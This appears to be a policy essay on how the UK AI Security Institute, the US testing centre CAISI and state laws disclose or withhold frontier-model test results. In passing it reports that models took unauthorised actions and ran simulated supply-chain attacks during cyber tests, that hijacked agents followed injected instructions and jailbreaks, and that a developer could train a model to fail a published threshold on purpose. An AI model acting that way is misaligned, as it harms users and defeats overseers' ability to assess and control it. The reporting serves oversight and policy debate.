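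*An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security*, a memo by Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee published by the Federation of American Scientists, instead proposes a clearinghouse for reports of dangerous findings. Under the proposal, Congress would fund the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, to receive reports on "dual-use" capabilities, which can serve both attack and defence. The bureau would sort the reports by urgency and pass them on, to give defenders as much time as possible before the public found out. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, a longer version by O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), describes the process for sharing this information among developers, government agencies and other companies.

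A clearinghouse could warn defenders much faster than a register with a fixed waiting period, but it receives a report only if someone finds something and decides to send it. If no reports arrive about a model, the clearinghouse has no list of tests to check for missing results. The two would work better together, because an official who saw that the result of a registered cyber test was overdue could ask the developer or the institute for it, even if the public had to wait.

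The blog post on AI safety experiments concludes that a registration database for the field is probably not worth the effort, because researchers might not cooperate, reviewers would have better things to do, and writing up failed experiments takes time. It suggests small grants for publishing negative results instead. These objections are strong for a voluntary scheme that covers hundreds of separate researchers, but weaker for a single institute such as AISI, which could fill in the form from paperwork it already has. Persuading developers to accept a public due date would be much harder, because they can still refuse to hand over the next model.

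## What Britain's AI Security Institute publishes

AISI keeps no public register of its tests, so outsiders learn about them from what the institute and the developers decide to publish. The original plan sounded more open. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government's founding document for the institute, described "publicly accountable evaluations" of AI systems as a key job for governments.

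By February 2024 the institute had narrowed what it offered to publish. In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), AISI said it would keep its methods confidential, publish "a select portion" of the results, and withhold proprietary, sensitive and national-security information. It gave no criteria for what counts as sensitive and no deadline for publishing the remaining results.

### Access by agreement

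AISI can't order a developer to hand over a model, so it relies on agreements. It has memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, and in December 2025 it announced an expanded partnership with Google DeepMind. A partnership with Microsoft followed in May 2026 and covers tests of high-risk capabilities and safeguards.

The institute doesn't try to test every model. In 2024 it chose models by rough signs of risk, such as how much computing power the developer had used in training and how many people would be able to use the model. If the institute hasn't tested a model, it may have considered the model low-risk or lacked the staff, or the developer may have refused.

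AISI's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, wrote in *Our First Year* that its tests are not "government safety certificates" and that AISI never endorses a model's safety. AISI also does not guarantee that its feedback to developers is accurate. The FCA had trouble with firms that treated admission to its sandbox as an endorsement. AISI's disclaimer is a sensible precaution against the same problem, though it can only inform people who read it.

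AISI can test, without an agreement, any model that is already on the market, because it can use the model like any other customer. But by then it is too late to warn the developer before release, and AISI usually can't see how the safeguards work or switch them off.

### From colours to names

AISI published its first test results in May 2024, referring to the five models by colour instead of name. It asked the models more than 600 private questions on chemistry and biology. Several completed simple hacking challenges meant for high-school students but struggled with university-level ones. All five were "highly vulnerable" to basic jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

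Readers could check almost none of this because they had neither the test questions nor the models' names. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that they also didn't know whether AISI had tested the latest versions. In October 2024, AISI referred to its published results on four models, not five, and the models' anonymity makes it hard to work out why.

All five models failed the jailbreak tests, so hiding their names matters less for that result than for those where the models differed. Some models gave harmful answers even when nobody tried to get round their safeguards, and a business choosing between the five would have wanted to know which ones.

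These models were already on the market when AISI tested them in April 2024. In its *Fourth progress report*, published the same day as the results, AISI mentioned that it had also tested a frontier model (one of the most advanced of its time) before release. It promised to "share more in due course" but didn't name the model.

At the end of 2024, AISI published its first reports that named the models tested. AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, and published their findings on 19 November and 18 December respectively. Both reports were called "pre-deployment" evaluations because the tests took place before the models were released, but the reports came out afterwards. Anthropic had released its model in October, and OpenAI had released o1 earlier in December. Readers could now compare a government's findings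 with a developer's own claims about the same model, though too late to influence the release.

AISI's blog then went eleven months without another post that named a tested model in its title or summary. The next one, in November 2025, was about alignment, meaning whether a model's behaviour matches what people intend. It covered three Anthropic models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5.

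### Trends without names

In December 2025, AISI combined two years of results in its first trends report. AISI acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had until then shared results mainly within government and with AI companies.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows the direction of the whole field well. Models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In one study, non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times higher odds of writing a workable plan for a virus experiment than those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI also published some of its method, including human experts' scores on its question sets and its usual number of repeats, which was ten per task for each model.

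The report is much less useful to readers interested in a particular model. AISI didn't intend it to compare models or developers, and several of its charts show only the best result so far, so they omit models that did worse than the leader. It covers models released up to October 2025, so publication again came after release.

AISI found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested. But experts needed about 40 times as much effort to break one leading model's safeguards against biological misuse as to break those of another released six months earlier. AISI calls them Model A and Model B, so readers cannot identify them. A government department choosing a supplier would want to know, and the developer of the model with weaker safeguards would have more reason to improve them if its customers knew.

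There is a good reason to withhold these names, because identifying Model A would show attackers where to start, a risk Bostrom calls an attention hazard. That reason no longer applies once the developer repairs the weakness or withdraws the model, and AISI could publish the name then. It would need to set a date in advance, because otherwise nobody has much reason to go back to an old result.

### Findings that developers publish

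Some of AISI's work reaches the public through the companies. In September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of how they had worked with AISI and the American centre to find and fix weaknesses in their safeguards. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* is a short post that mainly directs readers to those accounts.

This arrangement lets a company describe its safeguards without revealing more than it wants to, but it also lets the company control how the work is presented. Readers can compare the two companies' accounts, but without an independent list of what the testers found, they can't tell whether the accounts omit a weakness. The accounts describe continuing work rather than a test of one model, so they don't fit neatly into testing before or after a release.

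System cards are the other way AISI's findings become public. They normally come out with the model, which is a clear advantage over AISI's own reports, but the developer controls the document in which the outside tester's findings appear.

The card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September 2026, shows how this can work, although the tester was METR, an American nonprofit, not AISI. METR (2026) explained that it drafted a summary, that Anthropic could review and edit the text, and that METR approved the final version. The opening summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes METR's work as "external testing" that supported Anthropic's own view of how well the model could automate AI research.

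METR describes the evidence more modestly. It relied mainly on background information about earlier models and on what Anthropic provided, including scores on 212 benchmarks, questionnaire answers and an interview with an employee. It ran a few tests of its own, with ten working days of access. Someone who read only Anthropic's summary would probably assume METR had done more of the testing itself. Readers can notice the difference because METR chose to publish its terms, and a government institute could attach the same kind of note to every passage it contributes.

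### Named reports in 2026

AISI named models much more often in 2026. In April, it published a report on Claude Mythos Preview while only selected organisations could use the model. Most people could therefore read a government's findings about the model before they could try it, which is rare.

In May, AISI published results for Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on two cyber ranges, which are imitation networks for practising attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company. Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

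These counts let readers check how strong the comparison is. If the two models were equally good at "The Last Ones", a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 37% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples). The result is therefore weak evidence that Mythos Preview is better than GPT-5.5 at this task, but strong evidence that both can do it, which matters more to defenders.

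The May post also shows that a model's name doesn't fully identify it. AISI used a newer version of Mythos Preview than in its previous report and warned that later versions of the same model can noticeably change AISI's estimates. A reader relying on the April report would have been out of date within weeks without any new model coming out. This is a good reason to publish the exact version.

Some of the later reports embarrassed the developers. On 4 August AISI disclosed Mythos 5's unauthorised actions during the July tests. On 23 October AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations of the incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counted unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs. It is unusual to have two accounts of the same events, and outsiders can compare them to check whether the tester and the developer disagree.

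On 28 September AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with software that other people will install. OpenAI had released the model about three and a half weeks before the report.

### How many models AISI has named

The titles and summaries on AISI's blog allow a rough count of the models it has reported on by name.

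| Date | Models tested | Models named in titles and summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 13 November 2024 | 16 | 0 |
| 18 December 2025 | more than 30 | 5 |
| 26 October 2026 | no total on the blog's index | 12 |

By the end of 2025, AISI had named fewer than one in six of its tested models in those titles and summaries. It may have named more elsewhere, because its full posts and research papers can mention other models. AISI also may not have published everything it found about the models it named.

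Seven of the twelve names date from 2026, which could mean that AISI is becoming more open about individual models or only that it is testing more of them. Without a current total of models tested, outsiders can't tell whether the share it names has risen.

Six of the named models are Anthropic's, three are OpenAI's and three are Chinese (GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3). None is Google DeepMind's, even though AISI had early access to Gemini 3. The trends report doesn't cover Gemini 3, which came out after the report's October 2025 cut-off. Google may have described the test in its own documents, and AISI may have found nothing worth a separate post. In the unravelling argument, outsiders treat silence about a known test as a bad sign, but here they would first need to know whether the developer or the institute had chosen to stay silent.

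### The dispute over access

Events in September and October 2026 showed that a developer's consent isn't always enough. The problem began in June, when the US temporarily restricted exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect banned foreign users. By July, the Trump administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

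Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved American organisations on 1 September without submitting it to AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. METR, a private organisation, had tested the model before its release, but the British government had not. The *Financial Times* made the news public about a week later. The Cabinet Office responded that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic".

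On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold new models back from AISI. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems first, and that the US took priority "because they're American companies".

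The official's claim that this was the policy for every new frontier model is hard to reconcile with AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra in early September, the same week OpenAI released it. OpenAI rated Astra's cyber capabilities as "critical", so the policy should have covered it. Washington may have made the request after that test, or applied it to one company before the other.

On 11 October, the *Telegraph* reported that developers could again share unreleased models with AISI. It credited the reversal to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan, the AI minister, according to Butcher's summary in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026). The White House and the two companies didn't immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

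AISI lost early access to at least one important model for reasons that had little to do with its own work, and regained it through diplomacy. This happened despite its agreements with developers and its April 2024 partnership with its American counterpart, which was supposed to include sharing access to models.

The best-known refusal in Britain is poor evidence of how much publishing discourages developers from participating, the last term in the earlier sum. Anthropic withheld its next model four weeks after AISI published its report on the Mythos 5 incident, but Politico's report suggests that American pressure was the more likely cause. Anthropic wrote at the time that it was coordinating with the US government to expand access. Less than two weeks after the reversal, it also published its own investigation alongside AISI's, which it probably would not have done if it had wanted to punish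 the institute for disclosing the incident.

There is also no sign that AISI softened what it published to win back access. It released its unflattering findings about GPT-6 Astra four days after the White House request became public. However, if AISI had chosen to withhold a finding, there would be no sign of that.

### Should testing be compulsory?

People in the British debate confuse two proposals that Parliament could adopt separately. One would give AISI a basis in law, which could protect its independence from ministers. The other would require developers to submit their models.

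In 2024 the government said it planned to put AISI on a statutory footing. Ilott and Leung welcomed this as a critical step towards "the power and independence" the institute needed, and argued that it would also give developers long-term clarity. In September 2026 AISI was still a directorate of a government department.

Ministers have since talked more about companies' duties. In October Narayan prepared to argue in a speech that developers can't be left to regulate themselves, and to announce changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Companies that run critical infrastructure would face tighter rules on reporting AI-related security breaches. The government would learn from these reports about attacks that had already happened, but AISI wouldn't get a model to test.

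A private member's bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel goes much further. It would ban work on superintelligent AI in Britain and make the government track and limit any technology that might lead to it. The tracking would presumably involve some testing, but the bill's main purpose is the ban, and most of the companies AISI deals with develop their models in the US.

Supporters of compulsory testing can argue that it would free AISI to publish. The institute could name a model with weak safeguards without worrying about losing access to the next one, and a developer that expected a bad result couldn't refuse to take part. AISI's reporting on models that anyone can download hints at what might change. In July 2026 it named GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and reported that their cyber capabilities matched those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. It had avoided that kind of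 comparison in the trends report, and these developers couldn't retaliate by withdrawing access.

The hint is weak, because naming a model that trails the leaders also creates less of an information hazard. AISI has also named Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 under the voluntary system, so it can name models without compulsory testing. Compulsory testing wouldn't guarantee publication either, since American bank examinations are compulsory and their ratings are secret. A British law that forced developers to submit models but let ministers decide what to publish might leave the public no better informed.

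Opponents of mandatory testing worry most that companies would be less candid and would cooperate later. AISI's joint work with Anthropic and OpenAI depended on details that the companies volunteered, and a law can't easily compel that kind of help. If the law sets a date for submitting a model, a company may see no need to cooperate before then, whereas a willing partner can provide unfinished versions sooner.

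Developers could also cite the Mythos 5 incident as an objection to compulsory testing. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access during the tests, which was its standard practice at the time, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. AISI has since changed that practice and tightened its security, but a company could reasonably ask for proof of containment before the law required it to hand over a model without those safeguards. A compulsory scheme would need security standards for the tester as well as duties for the developer.

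American policy may limit a British law more than any of this. A duty to submit models before selling them in Britain wouldn't have applied to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic initially offered only to American organisations, but it could have applied to Fable 5.1, the version for general use. If the law had also entitled AISI to test Fable 5.1 without its stricter safeguards, Anthropic would have had to either allow this or keep the model off the British market. But the US government had blocked foreign access to two models in June, and it could do so again if Britain insisted on testing first.

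Parliament could address part of the problem without compelling developers or getting Washington's agreement. It could require AISI to state, on the day a major model comes out, whether it had tested that model before release. The statement would not reveal any methods or results. On 1 September, the public would have learned immediately that AISI had not tested Mythos 5.1 before release, rather than having to wait for a newspaper to report it.

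## How US government testing became classified

AISI named more models in 2026 than in earlier years, but in June the White House told CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, to stop publishing its test reports. An executive order that month also classified the government's main test of hacking ability. CAISI kept publishing evaluations of Chinese models, so the halt was narrower than most accounts suggest. It had seldom published reports on American models even before the halt.

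### The DeepSeek evaluation

A report from 30 September 2025 is a good example of what CAISI used to publish. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI tested three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) alongside four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, including public ones and private ones that CAISI had built with universities and federal agencies.

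The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks. The differences in security were much larger. CAISI gave AI agents malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than the American ones to follow those instructions. In the simulated test environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

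A company choosing a model could act on this report because it named the versions tested and compared them with specific alternatives, while AISI's anonymous results of May 2024 did neither.

The report was also useful to the government that published it. President Trump's AI Action Plan told CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results by saying "American AI dominates". In 2025, CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. But by May 2026, DeepSeek's new model was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). CAISI's willingness to publish a result that didn't fit Lutnick's message makes its less flattering findings about DeepSeek more credible.

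CAISI also published guidance on methods. NIST invited comments on a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* until the end of March 2026.

### How many of the forty tests became public

By early May 2026, the centre's more than 40 evaluations seem to have produced only five reports on particular models. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026) also gave the total of more than 40 evaluations. The table lists the five reports and two from after the June order.

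| Published | Model tested | American models in the report |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (US) | Main subject |
| December 2024 | o1 (US) | Main subject |
| September 2025 | Three DeepSeek models (China) | Comparison |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (China) | Comparison |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro (China) | Comparison |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (China) | Comparison |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (China) | Comparison |

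Five out of more than 40 is fewer than one in eight, but this figure is rough because it isn't clear what the centre counts as one evaluation. If each comparison model counts separately, the first five reports contain results for at least 14 models, or about a third of the total.

Chinese models got fuller public evaluations. NIST's publication list shows no evaluation with an American model as its main subject since the centre became CAISI in June 2025. Part of the reason is that anyone can download the Chinese models, so CAISI, like AISI, needs no permission to test them. By contrast, CAISI's early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't provide for public transparency about testing, according to the Congressional Research Service.

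Results on American models were therefore mostly secret well before June 2026. Classification changes who can lift the secrecy. A developer can waive its own confidentiality and let the government publish, as Upstart did with the CFPB, but it can't declassify a government result.

### What the order provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design a testing scheme. The order required them to consult NIST, CAISI's parent body, but didn't mention CAISI.

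The scheme starts with a classified process for measuring a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". A model above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that decision after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director, who works in the White House. The threshold is based only on hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at breaking into computers would fall below it.

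The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access, under confidentiality and nondisclosure terms, for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. The developer and the government then choose those partners together.

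The order gives nobody the power to license AI models or require approval before release, so a developer can decline to take part. But the government has other powers that make refusal riskier. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to a letter from five senators on Senator Schiff's website (2026), Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it had to switch off both models for everyone. The department cited an undisclosed national security concern, later described as a narrow jailbreak finding. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June after private negotiations with Anthropic.

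The order doesn't guarantee the public any of the five things an authority can disclose:

| Item | What the order provides | What the public has learned anyway |
|---|---|---|
| That a test took place | No duty to announce it | The centre's total, and whatever developers mention |
| Method | Classified | That the tests measure hacking ability |
| Result | Shared with developers and researchers "as appropriate" | American scores in reports on Chinese models |
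| Decision | The NSA director designates models, with no duty to announce it | The June suspension, because users lost access |
| Harm during testing | No provision | Developers' accounts of accidents in their own tests |

The order also does not forbid disclosing most of them. It expressly classifies only the benchmarking process, so the government could announce that a model was covered without changing the order. It is unclear who decides when sharing a result is "appropriate". The order's next sentence assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director, but that may refer only to the decision to designate a model. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, read the phrase as also covering the sharing of results.

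### From the June halt to the November refusal

A month before the order, the government seemed to want more testing. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described May's testing agreements as a sharp change from the administration's earlier emphasis on rapid innovation without guardrails.

On 9 June, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's summary of the report, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The instruction came amid worries that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyber attacks or to develop biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing internally. Some officials thought the order gave a new group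 work that CAISI was already doing.

CAISI nevertheless published a 21-page report on GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on 17 July (NIST, *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026). Six days later it published joint results with AISI on Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The centre's list also includes a later item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. Under its new name, CAISSI, the centre has published draft guidance on measuring "uplift", or how much a model improves what a person can do. The draft is open for comment until February 2027.

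The Associated Press therefore overstated the change when it reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The instruction may still have blocked ready-to-publish reports on American models. Outsiders can't tell, because no register shows which tests had finished.

The government disclosed just as little about the new scheme. On 3 August, a White House official said the tests were final but gave no details of what they would measure or how the government would report the results, according to Rozen (2026) in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. On 10 September, CBS News (2026) reported that the White House still hadn't released the framework.

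By then the nonprofit Protect Democracy had gone to court, as Hale (2026) reported on 3 September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. It sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives people the right to request federal records but exempts classified information and confidential business information, among other things. The two sides reached an agreement later that month. But around the start of November, the National Cyber Director's office wrote to the nonprofit declining to produce key documents, according to The Information.

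Meanwhile the testing centre was losing its leaders. Its new director, the AI researcher Collin Burns, lasted four days in April, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The Associated Press story that ABC News carried on 8 November put the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's. The centre still had no permanent leader, and the head of NIST was running both. The story also reported that some people in the debate over the centre's independence think working closer to the president could bring it more prominence, and perhaps more money.

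### The case for a classified test

A published threshold would be easy to game. Suppose the government announced that a model was covered if it could exploit 60% of a known set of software flaws. A developer could train its model to fail a few of them, score 58% and avoid the 30-day wait. The model would be almost as dangerous as before, but the government would not get to examine it early. Secrecy makes this harder, though the order also lets agencies share assessments with developers, who have a reason to game the test.

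Classified information can also make the test better. One public benchmark, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, along with the patches that fix them. All of the flaws date from after 2023, but a recent model may have read about some of them in training. The NSA could use flaws and attack techniques that nobody outside government knows about. No model could have memorised the answers, so the test would measure how well models handle unfamiliar problems, but publishing it would give attackers working exploits.

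CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro gives some support to the case for private tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model seemed about two months behind the leading American models. On CAISI's own set of benchmarks, which included private tests, it was about eight months behind. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software bugs, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 44% and 60%.

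That comparison needs care because the two tests measure different skills. DeepSeek's model also lagged on a public set of hacking challenges for which DeepSeek hadn't reported results, scoring an estimated 32% against 46% for Opus 4.6. So some of the gap probably comes from who chose the tests. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, which guards against choosing tests to suit the results and doesn't require secrecy.

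Results can guide attackers even when the test stays hidden. A foreign intelligence service that knew which American model scored highest would know which one to steal. The threshold might also reveal what kinds of attack the government thinks its networks can't withstand. An official who is unsure about a result can withhold it and publish it later, but can't make it secret again once it is public. Models improve every few months, and hospitals and utilities are slow to repair their software, so a cautious official has good reason to wait.

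But secrecy also creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service points out that the order may concentrate sensitive details about models and cyber threats in federal systems, which would make those systems a target.

### Objections from Congress

Some critics of the halt accept most of this argument. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Budd praised the NSA's expertise and agreed that foreign theft and attacks were serious threats (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He asked the White House to let CAISI keep working alongside the other agencies and, "to the extent possible", publish its research. He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had shown American businesses which models to avoid.

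Representative Ro Khanna was more critical. In a letter of 13 August (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026), he asked Lutnick why CAISI had been blocked from publishing assessments and why it had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies. He also complained that the centre no longer published findings on Chinese censorship and propaganda, although the AI Action Plan had called for them.

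The published reports support his last point. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from December 2025, found that the model agreed with Communist Party talking points about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English. The GLM-5.2 report has no section on this, and the Kimi K3 report covers only cyber capabilities. CAISI may have been short of time, since it finished testing GLM-5.2 about three weeks after the model came out. But if officials ordered the omission, they can't justify it on security grounds, because a censorship score doesn't help anyone break into a computer.

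The five senators who wrote on 3 August, all Democrats, were more concerned about unpredictability. They argued that customers and allies will turn to Chinese models if they can't tell when Washington might cut off an American one. They cited a Chinese developer whose share price roughly doubled after the June suspension. This is weak evidence because they didn't name the company. If it was Z.ai, the release of GLM-5.2 four days after the suspension could explain much of the rise.

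Their request for a public process is more persuasive. They asked for the standards behind any restriction, the officials responsible, a way for companies to appeal and a role for outside experts. They also asked for an unclassified answer "with a classified annex if necessary", so that the administration would have to separate what needed secrecy from the rest.

### Outside assessors and published criteria

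The Federation of American Scientists has a plan for checking the classified test without publishing it. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and parts of MITRE, as outside assessors. These centres already do classified work for the government and don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The plan is modelled on FedRAMP, the programme through which the US government approves cloud services.

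The proposal would address the weakness of having one official both set and apply the standard. The federation concedes that another assessor would take time and money, but considers this manageable because these centres already have the staff and secure buildings. A harder problem is that the centres rely on contracts from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would therefore be less independent of the agency whose work they were checking than of the developers. An assessor could still catch technical mistakes, and the order currently provides for no such check.

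The federation's other proposal is for NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. A water company could then see whether it qualified for early access to a powerful model, and would have some basis for complaint if it were rejected. The criteria wouldn't reveal anything about how the NSA tests models.

### What the security argument covers

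The argument for secrecy is strongest for the test items, the exploits and the exact threshold, and almost nobody in this dispute asks the government to publish them. CAISI keeps some tests private and describes them in general terms. For example, its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports scores on a private test of 30 requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, but does not include the requests.

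The argument for secrecy is much weaker when applied to the fact that a test took place. Defenders of the policy could reply that naming an unreleased model would expose a company's plans, but the government could avoid this by waiting until the model is on sale. They could also reply that a list of covered models would give foreign spies a list of targets. This is less serious than it sounds, because developers publicise their models' abilities themselves. OpenAI publicly rated GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities as "critical", so a spy wouldn't need a government list to find it.

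There is less reason to keep the scheme's rules secret, including who decides, how long a review takes, how a company can object and what happens if it refuses. These rules wouldn't help an attacker, and companies need to know them when deciding whether to volunteer. Officials could publish the rules and revise them later if they want room to change the scheme as they learn, or worry that fixed rules could scare companies away. The order's rules on access and nondisclosure are already public, and publishing them doesn't seem to have weakened the scheme.

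Summary findings are the hardest case, because a bare score can still point attackers towards a model. But the government has already published such scores. The GLM-5.2 report came out more than five weeks after news of the halt, and it contains these results on ExploitBench:

| Model | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% |

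CAISI tested the three American models with some of their safeguards switched off to measure their maximum capabilities. An attacker could learn from a government report which of them was best at exploiting software flaws, but only if the report was officially about a Chinese model.

The Kimi K3 results were less specific. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, while "the most cyber-capable U.S. models", which the report doesn't name, averaged 28.5. The report also gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, compared with 21.4% six days earlier. It doesn't explain the difference, which could be due to a change in the set-up. If both scores had been classified, only people with clearance could have seen the discrepancy and asked about it.

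Defenders of secrecy can fairly reply that a score on a public benchmark reveals less than a score on the NSA's test. They can also argue that fixing software flaws protects the public better than publishing reports, and the order does create a clearinghouse to find flaws and distribute patches. Even if both points are right, the government could name a model some time after its release and state briefly whether it was above or below the threshold. The government might still lose some cooperation by doing so.

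The White House has said little to defend the halt. When the *Journal* asked about it, a spokeswoman replied that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort". Officials may have meant the halt to be temporary, since they imposed it while agencies implemented the order. But the White House finalised the tests in August, and in early December the centre's publication list still included no new report on an American model.

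## What developers must publish and may redact

With no new CAISI reports on American models, the public depends mostly on AISI and the developers for information. Developers used to decide alone what to put in their reports, but California, New York and Illinois have now passed laws that require some of the contents. The EU has a code of practice with a similar purpose. Under all four sets of rules, developers publish some information and give other information only to an authority.

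### What California makes public

*California SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does if so, how it uses outside testers and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The law doesn't set the danger thresholds, so each company writes its own rules and must then follow them. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. Without that duty, a company could weaken its framework and tell nobody. *Silent Revision* (2026) examines such undisclosed changes.

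The company must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. In it, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to follow its framework. A system card that contains all this counts as the report.

Two definitions narrow the duty. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage, so a company can leave out its tests for smaller harms. "Deploying" a model doesn't include giving it to someone mainly for testing. METR or AISI can therefore examine an unreleased model without triggering a report, and a company never has to publish one for a model it uses only internally.

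### Redactions and omissions

A developer may remove information from these documents if that is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to obey another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". It must also keep the removed information for five years.

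Suppose a test shows that a model can help a novice grow a particular virus. The developer could publish the score, redact the name of the virus and add a note that naming it would endanger public safety. Readers would know that something was missing, roughly what it was and why. A firm in an EU sandbox, by contrast, can block publication of its whole exit report without giving a reason.

Developers don't need approval to redact, and they don't have to send the full text to the state. An official who wanted to compare the published and full versions would first need some reason to be suspicious, and would then have to ask for the full one.

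The bigger gap is that SB 53 requires only summaries. Leaving an awkward result out of a summary isn't redaction, so the developer doesn't have to justify the omission or retain the omitted information. The main protection is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Omitting the one bad result from twenty tests might well count as misleading, but somebody would have to find out about it. The law firm O'Melveny puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to be required to publish these summaries.

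### What goes only to the state

Companies often use a model internally before they release it. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

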